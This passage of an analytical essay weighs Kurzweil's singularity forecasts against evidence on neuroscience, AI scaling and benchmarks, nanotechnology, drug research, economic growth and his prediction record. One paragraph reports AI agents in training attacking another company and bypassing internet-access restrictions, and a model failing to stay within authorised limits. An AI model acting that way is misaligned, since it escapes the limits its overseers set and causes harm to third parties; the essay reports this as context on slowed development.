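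Reading the finished genome doesn't reveal what it builds either. Myers gives the example of RHEB, a small brain protein that he says would take up about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's scheme. Biologists could not work out its function from the sequence, so they had to alter one protein at a time and measure what happened to the others. RHEB promotes the activity of one protein complex and inhibits that of another, and both effects depend on the state of the cell.

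Myers also predicted, correctly, that by 2020 no computer would be able to derive a complete description of a protein's functions from an unknown sequence. But he had named an easier problem, predicting the shape into which a protein folds, as an essential first step that nobody had solved. In late 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted most of the shapes in an international test with high accuracy. AlphaFold was a neural network trained on known protein structures, and it did not simulate the physics of folding step by step.

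### Scanning the brain

In *Progress at light speed* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2005), Kurzweil said he could give a "very accurate" figure for the resolution of brain scanning in 2014. He told Allen that scientists would work out how each type of neuron behaves and how the brain's modules connect, and that AI engineers would then borrow the brain's methods rather than copy it blindly.

Myers mainly objected that a growth rate can't produce a date without a starting point and a target. Kurzweil had not measured how much scientists knew about the brain or how much they needed to know. The target is hard even for neuroscientists to define. An interviewee in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* said, "I think we will never know when we have understood the brain."

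In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, the science journalist John Horgan argued that neuroscience and genetics had mostly uncovered deeper layers of complexity, citing the disappointing medical results of the Human Genome Project and a series of failed Alzheimer's drugs. Failed drugs are only indirect evidence about the brain's design, but neuroscientists describe the same pattern in their own field. In the podcast episode *What do brains and weather systems have in common?*, David Eagleman and Nicole Rust discuss a standard textbook on the principles of neuroscience that grows thicker with each edition, and say it should be getting thinner if it really contained principles.

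*The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) also defends Kurzweil, arguing that scanning lets people simulate systems, including the brain, without understanding them. Simulating the roundworm *C. elegans* is a small-scale test of this claim. Researchers published the wiring diagram of its 302 neurons in 1986, yet decades later simulations still reproduced only parts of its behaviour. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but leaves out much about how strongly they affect one another and how chemical signals change their activity. Allen and Greaves make the same point when they say that a diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight.

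Scanning has improved greatly since then. In 2024 researchers published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. Between the worm and the fly, the largest complete map doubled in size about every four years. The human brain has some 86 billion neurons, so reaching it would take another 19 doublings, or about 80 years at that rate. Two maps are weak evidence of a trend, and progress has been faster recently, but the rate would have to rise several-fold to produce a human map by 2045. Physical limits may also make it hard to record a living brain. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, considers the possibility that explaining even immediate behaviour would require scientists to record a large share of the brain's neurons individually while stimulating many others.

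One reader answered Myers by citing the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who believed that a computer could simulate the whole human brain within ten years. Markram later launched the European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran for ten years and ended in 2023 without producing such a simulation. Kurzweil predicts that we will understand the brain's basic principles by about 2030, but Novella notes that this goal is vague enough for Kurzweil to declare success at almost any time.

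### The method that worked

The breakthrough came from the approach that Allen and Greaves had discussed least. In 2012, a year after their essay, three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network called AlexNet in an image-recognition contest and won by a wide margin. A neural network is a large set of simple units joined by adjustable connections. During training, a computer calculates how much each connection contributed to an error, changes that connection's strength slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for millions of examples. Researchers had known this technique since the 1980s. The main difference by 2012 was that they had over a million labelled pictures and graphics cards fast enough to train on them.

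Language models use the same procedure to predict the next word in a text. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found a regular relationship between the computing used in training and the model's error L, a measure of how badly it predicts:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here C is the amount of computing, used as efficiently as possible. By this formula, ten times as much computing lowers the error by about 11%. This gave developers a measured link between hardware and software performance, which Kurzweil's argument had lacked. But the formula predicts only the error, not what abilities a model will have at a given error or how low the error must go for human-level intelligence.

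The law also helps to assess Novella's 2010 objection that in some fields each small improvement might be ten times as hard as the one before, which would cancel out exponential progress in the tools. If computing per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, a fixed budget would buy one such improvement every five or six years. Novella's example was speech recognition, where accuracy had improved more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. He was right that small gains can take enormous increases in computing. Yet by 2017 Microsoft's neural networks were transcribing a standard set of telephone calls about as accurately as professionals, partly because researchers had changed the method and were spending much more on computing.

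These networks are partly based on the brain, since the first artificial neurons were simplified versions of real ones. But the transformer's inventors did not need a detailed brain scan or a theory of human thought to design it. Allen and Greaves were right that brain science would be slow, but they wrongly assumed that capable software depended on it.

Large language models also show that the genome argument was only partly right. A program that defines and trains such a model can be a few thousand lines long, while the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, contains 405 billion learned numbers. As Kurzweil said, a short design plus a lot of learning can produce a very complicated system. But researchers took decades to find that short design, and they still can't explain much of what a trained model does by reading its numbers.

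### How fast does AI software improve?

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing a newer method needs to match an older result. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the requirement halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5 to 14 months. The difference becomes huge if the trend continues for a decade:

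| Time for the required computing to halve | Reduction after ten years |
|---|---|
| 5 months | 17 million-fold |
| 8 months | 33,000-fold |
| 14 months | 380-fold |

Even the slowest of these rates is faster than the growth in computing per dollar, which doubles every 1.7 years. Software for language models has therefore not stagnated. But a forecaster who extends the trend has to choose among results that differ by a factor of more than 40,000.

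Like Grötschel's figures, this measure concerns how little computing programmers need to repeat something they can already do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 study from Epoch AI, also compares models trained with similar amounts of computing to estimate how much more capable the newer ones are. That comes closer to what Allen and Greaves wanted to know. The estimates range from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on the study's own scale of capability. All are above zero, but the highest is sixteen times the lowest. The study's direct estimates of the fall in required computing also vary very widely.

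Some progress in algorithms depends on hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations tested individually on small models, together with others from the literature, explained less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the remainder came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computing. Progress was much slower for small models. A developer given the transformer design in 2012 would have gained far less from it than a company with a modern data centre.

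More computing power does lead to better software in a limited sense, because cheap computing lets researchers run more experiments and makes some algorithms worthwhile that would have been useless on older machines. Hardware and software are therefore difficult to separate, though both Kurzweil and his critics tend to treat them separately.

### Was Kurzweil right for the wrong reasons?

A defender of Kurzweil can say that he was right about the importance of computing power, even if he got one mechanism wrong. He believed in neural networks long before they worked well. According to The New Republic's *The Prophet*, computers in the 1960s were too weak to test the early models properly, but he never doubted that they would catch up. Rich Sutton (2019), a leading AI researcher, makes the general case in *The Bitter Lesson*. He writes that researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision repeatedly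 tried to build human knowledge into their programs, which eventually lost to methods that used more computing for search and learning. On this view, once hardware is cheap enough, somebody will find a way to use it. A forecaster doesn't need to know how, and Kurzweil's 2005 claim that the method would come from studying the brain was only his best guess.

A critic can answer that AI's progress doesn't support Kurzweil's argument, because it came about in a different way than the argument described. Developers relied on vast amounts of text from the internet and on a 2017 invention that no trend line predicted, rather than on brain research. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, the title of a September 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast piece, suggests that even new algorithms may be getting too much of the credit. Developers also made up for slow progress in chips by spending far more on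 them. If the price of computing had determined how fast AI advanced, as Kurzweil's argument implies, AI should have fallen behind his schedule along with the chips.

The critic explains the timing better, but spending can't fully replace cheap hardware. At 1990 prices, no company could have afforded to train a modern language model, so the long decline in the cost of computing was necessary even if it didn't set the date. The defender's case is therefore stronger for the claim that machines would become much more capable in the first half of this century than for any particular year, and the 2029 forecast can't be tested yet.

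The failed mechanism matters more for Kurzweil's 2045 singularity than for human-level AI, which can come from a network that works nothing like a brain. The singularity also requires people to extend their own minds with machines, and engineers must know in detail how brains work to make that possible. Progress in language models doesn't directly provide that knowledge, although AI may help neuroscientists acquire it.

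### What the 2026 results add

Recent results on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems, make it hard to argue that AI software can only repeat familiar answers. When the collection launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the one problem that had defeated every AI system. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had found errors in many problems and cut the set from 50 to 43. But the corrections can't account for most of such a large rise. Neither can cheaper chips, since computing per dollar improves only about 1.6-fold in fourteen months at Epoch AI's average rate. The rest had to come from better methods, better data or more spending.

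ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn unfamiliar tasks by placing it in game-like environments without instructions, where it has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, put the best AI score at about 0.5% around the test's release in March 2026 and at 30% in July. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the program that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working information, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

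The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models, and does not claim that Astra is human-level AI. Both results come from the same model on the same day, so the 37-point gap shows that the software around a model can make a large difference to what it achieves. A critic can reasonably reply that people don't need a special harness to play an unfamiliar game.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, says large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, 2026). He has long argued that they lack a reliable model of the physical world, lasting memory, and the ability to plan by predicting the consequences of their actions. He often compares them with a teenager, who learns to drive in about twenty hours of practice. High scores in mathematics don't answer his objection, because mathematics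 problems are already written in symbols. ARC-AGI-3 is a closer test, since the player has to explore and plan, but its game worlds are much simpler than a busy street.

LeCun's objection is narrower than Allen and Greaves's. He still wants to train neural networks on large amounts of data, using video and other sensory input as well as text, and he doesn't think researchers must first explain the human brain. If he is right, spending more on today's language models will not produce human-level AI, but the same data centres could train whatever replaces those models.

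## Do the predictions hold outside computing?

Kurzweil expects the singularity to bring not only intelligent machines but also robots small enough to travel through the brain, medicine that outpaces ageing, and rapidly accelerating economic growth. These other changes aren't measured in calculations per second, so he needs a reason to apply the computing trend to them. In the 2005 chapter that Alan reproduces, Kurzweil reclassifies them as information technologies. "Drugs are essentially an information technology," he writes, and he claims that their price-performance doubles every year, as it does for computers and DNA sequencing.

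The argument is that once researchers can express a field's problems as data, they can work on them with computers, this work gets cheaper as computers do, and the field's products then improve at the same pace. The claim about research is often right, but the products improve at that pace only if processing information was most of the cost to begin with, as it is for sending a letter but not for building a house.

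Kurzweil's own example is AIDS drugs, which fell from tens of thousands of dollars per patient per year to nearly $100 in poor countries. Most of that drop came around 2001, when Indian manufacturers began to sell cheap generic copies. Such competition can cut a price dramatically but can't keep halving it. In 2023 the Global Fund, which buys medicines for poor countries, paid about $45 for a year of standard treatment. If the price had halved every year from $100 in 2005, a year of treatment in 2023 would have cost less than a tenth of a cent.

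*The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (Kurzweil, 2003) describes a tabletop machine that would make the second step true of almost everything. It would build clothes, computers or cooked meals out of molecules for pennies per pound, so the only valuable part of a product would be the software that describes it. Much of Kurzweil's forecast for the physical world depends on whether engineers can build such a machine.

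### Smalley against Drexler

The engineer Eric Drexler made the idea famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He called the machine an assembler, a device that positions reactive molecules precisely enough to control how they bond. The idea's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules.

In 2001, Smalley argued that an assembler would have to hold every atom involved in a reaction to control it, but its "fingers" would also be made of atoms and would not all fit in the space. He called this the problem of fat fingers. He also argued that the fingers would be sticky, because an atom that bonded to one might not come off.

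*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the four letters in which the two men debated this. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers and would bring together whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded to one another. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines of living cells, do precise chemistry this way.

Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from and what they could make. He said enzymes work only in water, and chemistry in water can't produce steel, a silicon crystal or most other materials of modern technology. An assembler that worked without water, he said, would need a chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

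Drexler answered that he had a factory in mind, not a cell. Tiny computer-controlled conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together and keep apart any that shouldn't react. He calculated that a well-chosen reaction could run a million times a second as reliably as a digital switch. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it usually wouldn't be the desired one. He thought very few reactions would work reliably, and that doing better would require a tool much like an enzyme.

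Kurzweil took Drexler's side. He pointed out that some enzymes work in organic solvents, and a few even on vapours, which refutes Smalley's general claim that enzymes need water. He also cited microscopes that can place single atoms with a fine probe, and life as proof that molecular machines can build things. But Smalley had already accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry. The question was whether a dry machine could do it with a wide range of materials, and living cells don't show whether one could.

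A year later, The New Atlantis (2004) judged that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. This was fair in that Smalley had not shown that assemblers break any physical law. But the lack of a proof that assemblers are impossible is not enough to support a date for their arrival. Kurzweil expected molecular assembly by the 2020s because the parts of machines were shrinking fourfold in each dimension every decade. Chipmakers have made parts far smaller than 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), his threshold for nanotechnology. But they do it by projecting patterns of light onto silicon, which can't build an object molecule by molecule, so the smaller parts did not lead to an assembler.

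### Jones and the robots in the bloodstream

The physicist Richard Jones made a more detailed case in his 2004 book *Soft Machines* and a 2008 essay for *IEEE Spectrum*. He accepts that nanoscale machines are possible, since cells are full of them, but doubts that they can look like shrunken factories. At that scale, water behaves like treacle, surfaces stick together, and molecules constantly batter every part. These conditions would hinder rigid gears and bearings, but the cell's machines use them. For example, a protein folds into its working shape because the battering moves its parts around until they stick in the right places.

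Jones also listed problems that Drexler's supporters would have to solve. The surface of a tiny diamond part may rearrange itself into something more like graphite. Friction could waste much more energy than the designs allow for. A machine with a vacuum inside must take in fuel and raw materials from wet surroundings without letting in anything else.

Kurzweil's partial reply is that stiff, diamond-like parts vibrate much less than proteins, and that a sealed casing would keep water out. This could protect the machinery inside, but it doesn't explain how the machine would exchange materials and signals with the body, which is the purpose of a medical robot.

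In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that in the 2020s people would "routinely have nanobots" in their bloodstream to keep them healthy and improve their minds. He now expects the nanobots for the brain in the 2030s. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll 'expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045'* quotes him describing robots "the size of molecules" that enter the brain through its capillaries without surgery.

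Nobody has built a robot like this. The closest devices in medicine are particles that carry drugs or vaccines, and these particles have no computer or motor. In 2018 researchers reported folding DNA into tiny tubes that opened inside the blood vessels of tumours in mice and released a clotting agent. Each tube is a molecular machine, but it performs only one action and cannot repeat it.

Brain implants have advanced faster, with a different method. Neuralink's surgeons open the skull, and a robot inserts about a thousand electrodes. Synchron, a competitor, avoids open brain surgery by passing a metal mesh with 16 electrodes through a vein in the neck. The mesh is about eight millimetres wide, roughly a thousand times the width of a capillary.

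This technology also has a trend line. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, going from a thousand neurons to a million takes about seventy years. A new technique could speed this up, but Kurzweil's schedule depends on that happening.

### Cheap genomes and expensive drugs

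DNA sequencing is the best example of a biological field that kept pace with computing, and for a time it improved faster. Its cost figures come from the US National Human Genome Research Institute. In 2012, Jack Scannell and three colleagues measured the output of drug research. The life expectancies are official US estimates.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Average pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of sequencing a human genome | $95 million (2001) | about $500 (2022) | Halved every 1.2 years |
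| New drugs approved per billion dollars of research, after inflation | 1950 level | About one-eightieth of it (2010) | Halved about every 9 years |
| US life expectancy at birth | About 77.5 years (2005) | 79.0 years (2024) | Rose about one month a year |

Even DNA sequencing did not improve smoothly. Its cost fell sharply after 2007, when new machines began to read millions of fragments at once, but between 2015 and 2022 the cost took about five years to halve.

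Scannell and his colleagues called the decline in drug output per dollar "Eroom's law", after "Moore" spelled backwards. They suggested several causes. A new drug has to improve on all the effective ones already on the market, many of them now cheap. Regulators add requirements after each safety failure and rarely remove them. Companies also came to rely on testing huge numbers of molecules against a single biological target, which is fast but predicts poorly what will help a patient. Output per dollar has recovered somewhat since about 2010 but remains far below the level of the 1950s.

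Computing can speed up the design of vaccines and drugs, but testing them takes months or years. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Testing and manufacturing took until December, even with governments paying to run many of the stages in parallel. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target and a molecule for a lung disease in about 18 months. The results of a 12-week trial in 71 patients appeared in 2025, four years after the company chose the molecule. A faster computer doesn't make a disease progress sooner, so doctors still have to wait to see whether a treatment works.

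Kurzweil expects AI to eventually replace much of this testing with simulated patients. That would remove the bottleneck only if the simulations could predict how a new molecule affects a whole human body. Researchers would first have to check those predictions against many real trials.

His boldest medical forecast is "longevity escape velocity", the point at which science extends people's remaining life expectancy as fast as ageing reduces it. In the interview that PC Gamer quotes, he expects it in the early 2030s. An American of 65 loses only about nine months of remaining life expectancy by living another year, because the average already allows for people who die during that year. But the remaining life expectancy of 65-year-olds rose by only a little over one year between 2005 and 2024, or less than a month per year, so progress would have to become at least ten times faster.

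Past gains have not sped up along with digital technology either. In *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, the commentator deBoer argues that the barrier he sums up as "bits are easy, atoms are hard" still stands. In the United States, for example, infant deaths fell from about 100 per thousand births in 1915 to 12.6 in 1980 and 5.6 in 2022. The decline was faster in the earlier period, even as a yearly percentage, and its main causes then were clean water, better nutrition, vaccines and antibiotics.

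Kurzweil could still be right about the 2030s if AI transforms biology. But that would be a sharp break in the life expectancy trend, so he can't defend the forecast by pointing to how reliable long trends are.

### Does cheap computing take over the economy?

In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), the economist John Quiggin explained why a spectacular fall in the price of computing might hardly affect economic growth. His argument depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. If the elasticity is exactly 1, a 1% fall in price raises the quantity people buy by about 1%, and total spending stays the same. If it is higher, spending on computing rises as the price falls, and computing takes up a growing share of the economy. If it is lower, computing becomes so cheap that it is a negligible part of the economy.

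In the following table, computing starts at 3% of all spending, and its price halves ten times relative to everything else. That would take 17 years at the rate Epoch AI measures for AI chips. Each halving multiplies the ratio of spending on computing to other spending by 2^(e − 1), where e is the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Computing's share of spending after ten halvings |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
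| 0.9 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 1.1 | 5.8% |
| 1.5 | 50% |

Quiggin calls this a knife-edge because only an elasticity very close to 1 lets the economy continue as it has, with growth of about 3% a year. But the table shows that a small departure from 1 has a limited effect over a couple of decades. An elasticity of 1.1 would eventually let computing take over, but its share less than doubles in the first 17 years.

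In October, Quiggin (2026) reprinted his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book in *The Singularity has been postponed*. He says in the introduction that he had rediscovered the argument while reading a current debate about AI and growth. He reposted it on 29 November in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), this time applying it to the price of AI output. If superintelligent AI arrives, he expects AI to take over the economy. Otherwise, AI may transform fields such as coding and mathematics while leaving others much as they are, and most of the money invested in data centres will be lost. He finds the second outcome "a bit more plausible" but says nobody can be sure.

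Investors are betting on a high elasticity. Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in capital in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 are about double that. They calculate that spending on this scale makes sense if the firms expect a boom that raises productivity in the AI sector by a factor of about 2.7. This is an estimate of what the firms expect, and they could be wrong, as telephone companies were when they built too much optical fibre in the late 1990s.

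### The missing growth

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) quotes an early version of Kurzweil's 2001 essay, in which he said that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year. From 2002 to 2024, growth exceeded that rate only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

The economist Arnold Kling proposed a tougher test on Econlib (2005). He reasoned that if innovation doubles every decade, productivity growth should double too, to 7% a year in the decade to 2015 and 14% in the decade to 2025. On that reasoning, output per person in 2025 would be more than five times the 2005 level. The Foundation for American Innovation puts output per person at about $44,000 in 2005 and $70,000 now, a rise of about 60%. That comparison appears to mix two price bases, and with consistent prices the rise is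 nearer 30%.

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil explains the gap by saying that GDP leaves out most of the value of digital products. GDP counts a smartphone only at the price its buyer pays, although the phone does things that no amount of money could buy in 1965. He prices the time Americans spend on social media and estimates that it alone gives them more than $1 trillion of value a year. This estimate assumes that an hour on social media is worth at least what the user could have earned in that time. Economists agree that GDP misses some of the value of free services, but $1 trillion is only about $3,000 per person, and the shortfall on Kling's test is at least $150,000 per person.

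### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2017), who compiled the long series on the cost of computing, asks what an approaching singularity would look like in economic statistics. He notes that the economy "does not run on bits alone", since every product needs some labour, energy or material. The effect of cheap information therefore depends on how easily it can replace those other inputs.

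In his model, labour and capital produce output, and technology makes each unit of capital more productive by a constant percentage h every year. If capital can't easily replace labour, the shortage of workers eventually holds back growth, however good the machines become. If it can replace labour easily enough (an elasticity of substitution above 1), labour matters less and less, and output approaches

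Y = cAK

where K is capital, A its productivity and c a constant. If society invests a share s of its output, and we ignore wear and tear, the growth rate of output is then h + scA. Since A grows exponentially, the growth rate keeps rising. This is the double exponential of Kurzweil's appendix, reached from standard economics.

In Nordhaus's example, where capital becomes 10% more productive each year and the elasticity is 1.25, growth explodes only after about 70 years. Wages also rise fast, even though almost all income goes to the owners of capital. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post on the paper's first version, points out that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

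Nordhaus set six tests. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates three of them monthly and adds new indicators. The table shows its ratings as of 1 July 2026.

| Nordhaus's test | His result in 2017 | Stanford's rating in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Left out, hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is accelerating | Negative | Neutral |
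| Capital receives a rising share of income | Positive, but about 100 years away | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing faster than output | Negative | Left out, direction unclear |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Positive, but more than 100 years away | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
| Hidden productivity gains appear outside information technology | Negative | Left out, hard to measure |

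The Stanford lab rates two of its twelve indicators as strong evidence of transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The two strong ratings are also weaker than they sound. The lab compares each indicator with the range it would expect if the 2010 level had persisted, so an old upward trend can get the top rating just by continuing. This happened with capital's share of income and with the share of software and research in business assets, which were both rising long before the current AI boom.

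Productivity is the most disputed indicator. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports Erik Brynjolfsson's claim that US productivity growth roughly doubled in 2025. Brynjolfsson thinks new technologies follow a J-curve, in which firms spend years reorganising before they see the benefits. Yet five months later, a tracker from the lab he directs showed no break in productivity growth. Productivity growth varies a lot from year to year, so one good year is compatible with both the J-curve and the tracker's result.

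These tests may not give much warning. Nordhaus got his dates, a century or more away, by extending slow trends in a straight line, which he called "a primitive exercise", although his own model predicts acceleration. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the 2021 version of his paper, one commenter objects that he relies on a small amount of short-term data. His estimates of how easily capital replaces labour also come from machines that could do only part of a worker's job, and AI that could do the whole job would change the quantity he was estimating.

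*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that runaway growth doesn't require capital to replace labour easily at the start. In its model, more capital produces more data, and the data makes capital more productive, until machines can take over whole tasks. Output then becomes infinite at a finite date. In the model, a country could therefore fail Nordhaus's first test and still be heading for a singularity. But the paper is theoretical, so it can't show whether real data is valuable enough to have that effect.

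A large enough jump in growth would be hard to dispute. The Foundation for American Innovation fitted a simple model to recent US growth and found that one quarter of 10% annualised growth would fall far outside the expected range, while one quarter of 5% would not. Elon Musk has forecast double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, a prediction we can check by about mid-2027.

### Stones in the stream

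In Alan's extract, Kurzweil answers the objection that institutions will slow progress. He says institutions have always been slow, and the trends he measures developed in spite of them. He says controversies such as the one over stem cells are "like stones in a stream", with progress flowing around them. When rules block one route, he argues, inventors find another, as internet telephony got around the regulation of telephone companies.

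Later research supported his stem-cell example. When he wrote, the US government was restricting funds for research on embryonic stem cells, and he pointed out that scientists had already found another route by turning skin cells into several other cell types. The Japanese researcher Shinya Yamanaka went further, turning ordinary mouse cells in 2006 and human cells in 2007 into cells much like embryonic stem cells. Although researchers got around the obstacle quickly, most treatments made from such cells were still in clinical trials nearly twenty years later.

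Kurzweil expects nanotechnology to transform energy and transport despite lock-in, the tendency of old investments to slow change. Both are changing, largely because of mass-produced solar panels and batteries. Electric cars made up more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide in 2024, but only about 4% of the cars on the road, because people keep a car for many years. Lock-in did not stop the new technology from spreading, but the lifetime of old equipment limits how quickly it is replaced.

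Modis argues that societies also slow a runaway trend when it becomes dangerous. His favourite example is road deaths in the United States, which stayed near 24 a year per 100,000 people from the 1920s to the 1980s while traffic grew enormously. He infers that people tolerate a certain level of danger and respond with laws, safer cars and better roads when it rises. The rate has since fallen by about half, so 24 was not a natural constant. The limit also applied to deaths, not to the growth in driving.

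In 2026 AI companies began to slow their own AI development. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 20 September an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), reported that OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), says the company also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

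These events count against the image of the stream, because developers delayed their own technology over its dangers. But the known delays have been short so far. The computing used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year, and at that rate a two-week pause forgoes growth of about 6%. A pause also moves a forecast for 2045 by only the length of the pause. To move it by decades, institutions would have to lower the growth rate and keep it low, as seems to have happened with drug research. One company's pause can't do this while its competitors continue.

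Governments have done less. The European Union postponed its main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In this case, lawmakers delayed the regulation rather than the technology. New York's law on the most advanced models takes effect in January 2027. The accord that six American technology companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary.

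The debate has continued since October. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, jefftk (2026) mentions attending a protest for AI regulation on 14 November. According to the economics blogger Noah Smith in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR found that progress at Anthropic had accelerated in late 2025 and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. The acceleration began before the pauses, so this finding doesn't show whether the pauses slowed anything.

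Firms are also slow to use the AI that already exists. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%. Slow adoption does not stop AI from improving, so it is weak evidence against the forecast of human-level AI by 2029. It is a bigger problem for forecasts about health and incomes, which depend on hospitals, factories and offices changing how they work.

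## How accurate have Kurzweil's dated predictions been?

Kurzweil's supporters often answer doubts about his forecasts by pointing to his record. In *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*, a 2026 newsletter, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis cites that record as a reason to expect human-level AI by 2029. Diamandis co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, and the newsletter offers a place at a private event with Kurzweil to anyone who buys 100 copies of Diamandis's new book. Kurzweil gave himself the 86% score, and two groups of outside volunteers who graded the same book of predictions gave him less than half that.

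### Where the 86% comes from

The 86% figure comes from *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, October 2010), in which Kurzweil graded 147 of his predictions for 2009. They all come from one book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, although Diamandis describes them as made "since the 1990s". Kurzweil counted 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86%.

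Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if it had not come true by the end of 2009 but he expected it to within a year or two. He defends the category with a scene from a film he was making. An AI called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029, so Kurzweil loses his bet with Mitch Kapor, and then she passes in 2033. He asks whose vision of the future was right, given that his critics expect such a machine in centuries or never. This is a reasonable way to judge a broad vision, but it means that 12 of the 127 predictions he counted as successes were still forecasts at the time. One said that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he included the printer on a person's desk, and he expected multi-core processors to supply the rest.

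Without those 12, he still scores 78%, so leniency about dates explains little of the gap between his grade and other people's. He told Fortune (2017) that the predictions in this 78% were right "exactly to the year". That overstates their precision, because a prediction counted as correct if it was true at the end of 2009, even if it had already come true by 2003.

Even the number of predictions is a matter of judgement. In January 2010 Kurzweil counted 108 in the same book and put 102 of them, or 94%, in his top two categories. By October he counted 147. Of the added predictions that he did not grade as correct, most were only partially correct. A later grader divided the book's description of 2009 into 172 statements.

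### What other people found

For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, recruited nine volunteers to rate 172 of Kurzweil's predictions on a five-point scale from true to false. One volunteer rated all 172. Of the ratings, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A separate group, recruited through the website Youtopia, gave harsher ratings.

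Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the book's predictions for 2019, which he split into 105 statements. 34 volunteers sent in 3,078 ratings. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 12% were "true", another 12% were "weakly true", and 52% were "false".

In 2022, Dan Luu, a programmer who writes about technology, compared Kurzweil with other futurists. He graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, which Diamandis had cited as evidence of Kurzweil's accuracy, and found that 7% were right.

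| Grader | Predictions | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu, 2022 | A Wikipedia list, various years | 7% | not given |

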